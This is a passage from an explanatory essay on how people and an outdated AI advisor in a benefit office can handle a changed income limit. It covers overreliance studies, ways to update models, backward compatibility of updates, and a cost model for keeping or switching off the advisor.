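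For the clerk, this is another reason to prefer a bare figure to a paragraph of argument. If the advisor describes a household as comfortably placed, she has to judge whether 22,000 is a comfortable income, and people tend to defer to the advisor on questions like that. With the figure, she only has to compare two numbers. But facts aren't a complete safeguard. In the nursing experiment, some participants saw the patient's vital signs with the relevant ones highlighted, and the highlights misled them too, though less than the predictions did. Adding highlights to a prediction made no significant difference.

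### Under time pressure

A clerk who has 480 minutes for 100 applications is under time pressure. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how such pressure affects people who have the correct rules in front of them. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The screen listed each alien's symptoms and the rules for choosing a medicine, so participants could check the AI's recommendation. The AI suggested the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a passable one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when it wasn't the best one.

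In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short reason for it immediately, and others saw them only after giving their own answer. A passable medicine earned half a point.

| | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer |
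|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |
| AI's answer first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
| AI's answer after own | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |

People who saw the AI's answer first followed 41 percent of its flawed recommendations without a timer and 59 percent with one. The right rules were on the screen the whole time, so access to a rule doesn't guarantee that people will use it. But the timer hardly lowered the scores of people with AI, while the scores of people without AI fell from 66 to 51 percent. Some of the overreliance was also sensible, because accepting a passable medicine saves time for the next patient.

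The clerk's decisions are either right or wrong, with no passable answers in between. If she accepted 59 percent of the wrong refusals she checked, she would correct only about four of the ten, and the office would end the day with 94 correct decisions. That's no better than when she took the files in order of arrival. Checking a refusal is much easier than judging an alien's treatment plan, so she would probably do better than this, but the experiment doesn't measure how much better.

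Time pressure may also affect people after it ends. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After a timed block, they kept working at much the same pace without the timer.

Some people resisted bad advice much better than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how much they overrelied on the AI, and only the half that overrelied less did better than both the AI and people working alone. This is partly true by definition, since accepting fewer bad answers raises a person's score. But the pattern largely held when they sorted people by overreliance in the first ten minutes and measured accuracy in the last ten. On hard puzzles, people who overrelied scored 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and 55 percent otherwise.

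A manager could find out fairly quickly who overrelies. In a follow-up study, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) deliberately included wrong recommendations in the series. Two of these were enough to classify people correctly 92 percent of the time. Easy puzzles worked best, since most people will accept some bad advice on a hard one. Those who overrelied said afterwards that they had made less effort and felt less pressure.

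Swaroop and colleagues then withheld the AI's recommendation from these people whenever the AI was uncertain, which improved their accuracy. An office with an outdated advisor can't copy this directly, because nothing would make the advisor uncertain about an income of 22,000. But the office doesn't need to plant wrong recommendations, because every refusal the advisor recommends for someone who earns between 20,000 and 24,000 is already wrong. After a week, a supervisor could count how many of these refusals each clerk had overturned.

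The people who overrelied less even used wrong advice to reach the right answer quickly, because they recognised that it was wrong. A clerk who sees a refusal next to an income of 22,000 can do the same.

### Rejecting advice that still holds

After overturning a dozen wrong refusals, the clerk might decide that the advisor is useless. If she ignored it completely, she would be back to 40 correct decisions a day, fewer than the 90 she would make by accepting every verdict without looking. Even so, an applicant might prefer waiting a day to being wrongly refused.

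*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) describes a long-standing ideal in this field, that people should trust a system as much as its demonstrated abilities warrant. With an outdated advisor, the right level of trust depends on the answer it gives. After the limit rises, the clerk can trust its grants completely but needs to check its refusals.

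The drone pilots only partly managed this. Those whose alarm mostly gave false alarms could have relaxed while it was silent, because it missed just one failure in ten. Yet they spent 11 percent of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13 percent for pilots with no alarm and 6 percent for those with a perfect one. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made them suspicious of the whole system. The pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures did better. They watched the gauges more than any other group, but when the alarm sounded, they looked just as promptly as pilots with a perfect one.

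Experiments with newer AI also show that errors discourage people from using it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people could use an AI to produce diagrams, and it failed on 10, 30 or 50 percent of them. The more errors people saw, the less they used it, and the effect did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, partly because they thought of AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. They would be right about an advisor with a fixed old limit. But these doubts can spread to other AI systems, so if an office keeps an outdated advisor for months, its clerks may also distrust the next one.

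The knee-scan results that Campagner and colleagues examined suggest that doctors can be reluctant to follow good advice even when the advisor has no history of errors. A notice about an outdated rule could give such people an excuse to ignore the advisor altogether.

When Cabrera and colleagues warned people about ten of the 30 items, they relied more on the AI for the other 20, where it was nearly always right. On hotel reviews, this greater reliance accounted for most of the improvement. A precise warning may therefore help people keep relying on the advice that is still good. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes would do little to help with that. The office's notice should say that people need to check refusals but not grants.

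Without the second half of that message, a careful clerk might spend two hours a day reopening ten grants, at 12 minutes each, and find all ten correct. She would then have time for only 30 of the 40 refusals, and two or three people who qualify would get a letter saying that they don't.

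## Telling the advisor the new rule, and what an update does to the team

Most of the clerk's extra work would disappear if the advisor applied the new limit of 24,000. The correction fits on one line, but often she can't make it because the software belongs to a supplier or only technical staff may change its settings. Someone with access still has to choose how to make the correction, and the methods tend to fail in different ways. The delays in the table are approximate.

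| Method | Main cost | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a written rule | Finding every place where the program uses the limit, and testing the result | Minutes for the edit, weeks if a supplier has to make it | One copy of the old limit survives, or the new rule needs a fact that the program never reads |
| State the rule in the prompt | A few extra lines with every application | Minutes | The model applies only part of the rule |
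| Retrieve current documents | Maintaining the collection | Until someone adds the new notice and marks the old one | The search returns an old document |
| Retrain or edit the model | Developers' time, computing and new tests | Weeks or more | The model gets cases wrong that it used to get right |

Changing the written rule is the best option when possible. If the advisor reads every income correctly and compares it with a stored number, replacing 20,000 with 24,000 makes all 100 verdicts right. An office whose advisor is a language model can get much the same result by using the model only to read incomes and doing the comparison in a spreadsheet. Either way, the program should keep the old limit and the date it ended, because that limit may still apply to applications from before that date.

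### A new rule in the prompt

The quickest way to correct a language model is to put the new rule in its instructions. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models use such information. They collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of medical guidelines, such as a different dose or a wider group of eligible patients. For each change, they asked a model for the current recommendation and gave it either the old recommendation plus evidence from the new guideline, only the old recommendation, or neither.

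The paper gives detailed outcomes only for models that had the new evidence, so it doesn't show how much worse they would have done from memory. For 90.2 percent of the changes, the answer from one small model, Qwen3-4B, was closer in wording to the current recommendation than the old recommendation was.

Being closer is an easy standard to meet. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge whether each answer reflected the change at all, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every important part of the new guidance.

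| Percentage of answers, with the new evidence in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected the change | 90.8 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Clinically correct | 80.2 | 84.1 | 91.6 |
| Included every important part | 58.5 | 59.6 | 77.9 |

All 14 models showed the same gap between noticing a change and applying all of it. Two surgeons checked 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete. Of those, 61 were clinically wrong, and the other 83 left something out without contradicting the guidance. GPT-5 also helped to build the test, which is a weakness, but it rated these 300 answers more leniently than the surgeons did.

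Zeng and colleagues tried telling Qwen3-4B more firmly that the new guidance comes first. Clinically correct answers rose from 80.2 to 82.6 percent, and answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but the share of complete answers hardly changed.

The clerk's change is probably easier than most of these, because a changed limit is short and resembles the old one, and models were more likely to apply changes like that in full. When one recommendation replaced another entirely, Qwen3-4B's answers reflected the change 94.5 percent of the time but included all of it only 41.1 percent of the time.

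Suppose a line in the prompt makes the advisor decide nine of the ten changed cases correctly. Its reliability rises from 90 to 99 percent, and it refuses 31 people instead of 40. If every decision must be correct, the clerk still has to check the refusals, but she can still sign the grants without reading them. At 12 minutes each, checking the refusals takes 372 minutes instead of 480.

### When the search finds last year's notice

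*Retrieval* means the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds along with the question. An office can update the advisor by adding a notice to the collection. But last year's notice covers the same subject in nearly the same words, so the search may find the old one instead.

In a September 2026 study, Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly without any document, then gave it a document supporting the superseded answer. On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30 percent of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37 percent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document.

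The office's advisor remembers the old limit, so the office has good reason to tell it to trust documents over memory. That instruction does the most harm when the search goes wrong, but it works very well with the right document. In the same study, six open models that received a current document gave the current answer on at least 86 of 87 medical questions.

Telling a model exactly when an old rule stopped applying prevents the error more reliably than a date on the document does. For each of 50 rules that had changed, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, once with a question date on which the rule was still in force and once with a later date. Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in only six of the 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in seven. When the prompt stated exactly when the old rule had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50. Llama switched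 in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters improved much less.

The office should therefore write the last day of validity on last year's notice, in the text given to the model. Deleting the notice would also stop the error, but the advisor would then have no source for applications from before the change. Making the search favour newer documents is less effective. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

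### Changing the model itself

Retraining and editing both change the numbers inside the model, so users no longer have to include the new rule with every question. Editing targets a single fact, and Zeng and colleagues cite research on whether such a change carries over to related questions. An edited advisor could answer "24,000" when asked for the income limit and still refuse a household with an income of 22,000. The office should therefore test an edit on applications rather than by asking what the limit is.

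Retraining needs examples of decisions that are correct under the new limit, and hardly any exist just after a change. An office that has written a program to create such examples by correcting last year's files already has the new rule in that program.

### Exchanging only the differences

Researchers in AI planning, where programs work out sequences of actions, have studied a way to correct an agent while telling it less. Two agents may have different models of the same task, meaning different beliefs about the starting situation, the goal, or what each action requires and achieves. *Model reconciliation* means finding the smallest set of differences that one agent must tell the other for both to accept a particular plan.

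Write $\pi^*$ for a plan that is the best available in the sender's model, and $M$ for the receiver's model. An explanation is a pair $(\varepsilon^+, \varepsilon^-)$ of things to add and things to remove such that $\pi^*$ is also a best plan in

$$(M \setminus \varepsilon^-) \cup \varepsilon^+.$$

In research on human-AI explanation, the machine usually gives information to the person. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats explanation largely as a way to bring a person's model into line with the machine's. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) also covers work in which the person supplies the information, for example as advice or a demonstration.

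Most methods assume that the sender knows the receiver's model, but a clerk can't inspect her advisor's model. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) replaces this assumption with a dialogue. The sender proposes a plan and a list of corrections, and the receiver either accepts, points out that a correction is redundant, says which step it can't carry out and why, or offers a shorter plan of its own. In the paper a robot corrects a person, but the steps work just as well with the roles reversed.

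Suppose the office may now pay a benefit only after checking both income and savings. The advisor knows how to check savings because it does so for another benefit, but its model requires only an income check before paying this one.

1. The clerk proposes her plan without any corrections: check the income, check the savings, pay.
2. The advisor finds that it could carry out this plan but that it has a shorter one, which is to check the income and pay. It sends back the shorter plan.
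3. The clerk tests the short plan against the current rules. Payment fails, because nobody has checked the savings. Either the advisor doesn't list a savings check as a condition of payment, or it assumes that the income check covers savings too. She can't tell which, and each would take one correction. She happens to start by telling it that the income check doesn't cover savings.
4. The advisor replies that this correction is redundant, because its model contains no such assumption. The clerk drops it.
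5. She proposes the other correction, that payment requires a savings check. The advisor can no longer find a plan with fewer than three steps, so it accepts.

If the advisor had never heard of a savings check, it would have replied in step 2 that it couldn't carry out the plan, and the clerk would have added the missing action. She always sends the shortest list she hasn't yet tried, so the list the advisor accepts is as short as possible.

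A short list can leave a lot uncorrected. If this applicant earns 15,000, the dialogue ends without mention of the income limit, and the advisor will go on refusing people who earn 22,000. Ho and Tran's example, about stacking blocks, also ends with one difference neither side has discovered. Brevity matters when a person reads the explanation, but a program can take in the whole notice, so the clerk would do better to send all of a written rule. The dialogue seems more useful for rules that nobody has written down, such as the conventions that slowed the experienced developers in METR's trial, because each shorter plan from the advisor would remind the expert of something she had forgotten to mention.

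Ho and Tran assume that both sides are truthful, use the same terms and understand each other perfectly. They tested the method between two programs, on 12 planning problems with six kinds of difference. The dialogues took one to seven rounds and produced the same answers as methods that have access to both models. A language model would be less dependable. The medical results suggest it could accept a correction and then apply only part of it.

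### How a better advisor can make a worse team

By the time a correction arrives, the clerk has adapted her routine to the old advisor's errors. She signs its approvals without reading them and checks its refusals. An update that shifts errors from refusals to approvals makes this routine unsafe, even if the advisor makes fewer errors overall.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update *compatible* if it introduces no new errors. Write $h_1$ for the old system and $h_2$ for the new one, and let $A(x, h(x))$ be 1 if the system's answer on case $x$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. The compatibility score is the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one also gets right:

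$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x)) \, A(x, h_2(x))}{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x))}.$$

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* tested whether compatibility matters to people, using the assembly-line game with the simulated AI called Marvin. Participants judged 150 objects, and after the first 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. For some participants, the updated Marvin failed on only part of the kind of object it had failed on before, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These teams earned more than teams whose Marvin never changed. For others, the updated Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right, and these teams earned less than teams without an update. The paper explains that they had to learn Marvin's weak spot again.

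Ordinary retraining pays no attention to this. The same paper describes classifiers trained first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, which predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. All of them got better at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility scores were between 0.40 and 0.76. At the lowest score, the new classifier was wrong on 60 percent of the cases that the old one had got right. (Part of this may come from a shift in the level of risk at which each classifier says yes, which the ranking measure ignores.)

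Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty during training for errors on examples that the old system got right. If $L$ is the usual loss, the new one is

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}(h_1(x) = y) \cdot L,$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $\lambda_c$ sets the size of the penalty. Some compatibility turned out to be cheap, but a lot of it cost accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, improved this trade-off by about 20 percent on average by fitting the penalty to individual users, and by up to 300 percent for some of them.

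After a rule change, the developer has to calculate compatibility and the penalty using the current rule as the standard. Otherwise the penalty would reward the advisor for keeping its old verdicts on the changed cases. By this standard, replacing 20,000 with 24,000 in a written rule is perfectly compatible, because every verdict that was already right stays right.

Replacing the whole advisor is riskier. Suppose the office switches to a language model that applies the limit of 24,000 but misreads five payslips out of 100. It refuses two people with incomes below 20,000 and grants the benefit to three with incomes above 24,000. Its reliability is 95 percent, up from 90, and its compatibility score is 85/90, or 0.94. The clerk still checks only the refusals. She checks all 29 in 348 minutes and corrects the two wrong ones, but she signs the three wrong grants. The team now gets 97 of the 100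 decisions right. With the old advisor, it got all 100 right in 480 minutes.

The score counts all five new errors equally, although only three get past the clerk. Bansal and colleagues also define a *local* version, which counts only new errors on cases where the person used to trust the system. This version is worse for the clerk, because she decides whether to trust the advisor by its verdict, whatever the case. It counts the two wrong refusals, even though she checks them, because she trusted the old advisor's grants in those cases. It leaves out the three wrong grants, which she accepts, because the old advisor refused those cases and she would have checked the refusals.

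Language models lose correct answers in the same way when developers update them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, predicted the lost answers across all tasks and updates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that such losses became rarer as a model family matured, but that going back to an older version could lose more correct answers than the upgrade had.

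An outdated advisor can be worth keeping for a while as a check on its replacement. Sheng and Lu suggest keeping the old model and sending it the questions on which the new one is most likely to have got worse. When a rule has changed, the office can use a simpler test and run both advisors on the same files. In the example, they disagree on 15 applications: the ten changed cases and the five misread payslips. If the clerk checks just those 15, she finds all five errors in 180 minutes. The comparison would miss a person with an income of 22,000 whom both advisors refuse, so she should also check a few of the refusals on which they agree.

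### Showing people what changed

A clerk who hears only that the advisor has improved doesn't learn which of her habits have become unsafe. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) compared ways of showing people how a policy has changed. In their game, a program moved across a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The 280 participants corrected its moves in five rounds, and after each round the system offered an updated policy, which could be better or worse than the old one.

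One group only read that the program had changed, and the update took effect automatically. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. The comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or a board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The last of these worked best for judging how the policies would do across many boards, especially when the update was harmful. In that case, people who saw the most revealing board chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for people who saw the familiar board, which is worse than tossing a coin. The researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm, but people seem to assume that a program has learned from their corrections.

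However, when an update helped, people who saw the familiar board were better at judging the update's effect on that board (89.8 percent versus 77.7 percent). They also felt that it showed more clearly how their corrections had changed the program. General satisfaction was about the same in all the groups that saw a demonstration, so asking users which display they liked would not have revealed which one helped them reject bad updates.

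Finding the most revealing board requires a score that already reflects the right goal. The game had such a score, and a benefit office can use the current rule. If a supplier demonstrates its update on an applicant with an income of 12,000, the clerk sees the application granted both before and after the update and learns nothing. An applicant with an income of 22,000 shows her the intended change. She most needs to see the five applications whose verdict changed even though they fall outside the range from 20,000 to 24,000. The experiment used a simple game and no experts, so it can't show how much such a display would help at work.

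### Keeping, correcting or switching off

The office can keep the outdated advisor, correct it or switch it off. To compare these options, count everything in minutes of the clerk's time. Let $M_{\text{old}}$ be the daily cost of working with the outdated advisor, $M_{\text{new}}$ with a corrected one and $M_{\text{off}}$ with none. Each includes the time she spends and a charge for every wrong decision and every file left undecided. If a correction costs $K$ and takes $d$ working days to arrive, and the new rule will stay in force for $D$ working days, the correction is worth making when

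$$K < (D - d)\,\big(\min(M_{\text{old}}, M_{\text{off}}) - M_{\text{new}}\big).$$

Until it arrives, the office should keep the old advisor if $M_{\text{old}}$ is below $M_{\text{off}}$ and otherwise switch it off.

After the rise to 24,000, a clerk who sees the income and page number for each refusal needs 120 minutes a day and makes no errors. Suppose a corrected advisor would leave her with only 30 minutes of spot checks a day, but the correction would take ten working days to arrive and use 900 minutes of other people's time. It would then save her 90 minutes a day, so it would save more time than it used if the new limit lasted more than 20 working days. For a limit that changes once a year, the correction is clearly worth making, and the outdated advisor is well worth keeping until it arrives.

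If the new rule uses years of residence instead of income, the old verdicts are no use to her, and any she accepts out of habit or haste raise $M_{\text{old}}$ above $M_{\text{off}}$. In that case, the office should switch the advisor off on the day the rule changes.

$M_{\text{new}}$ is the hardest quantity to know in advance because it depends on errors that nobody has seen yet. When the clerk has only verdicts to work from, the language model that misreads five payslips saves her 132 minutes a day compared with the old advisor, but it lets three wrong grants through. If she keeps her old routine, the switch is worthwhile only if a wrong grant harms the office less than losing 44 minutes of her time would.
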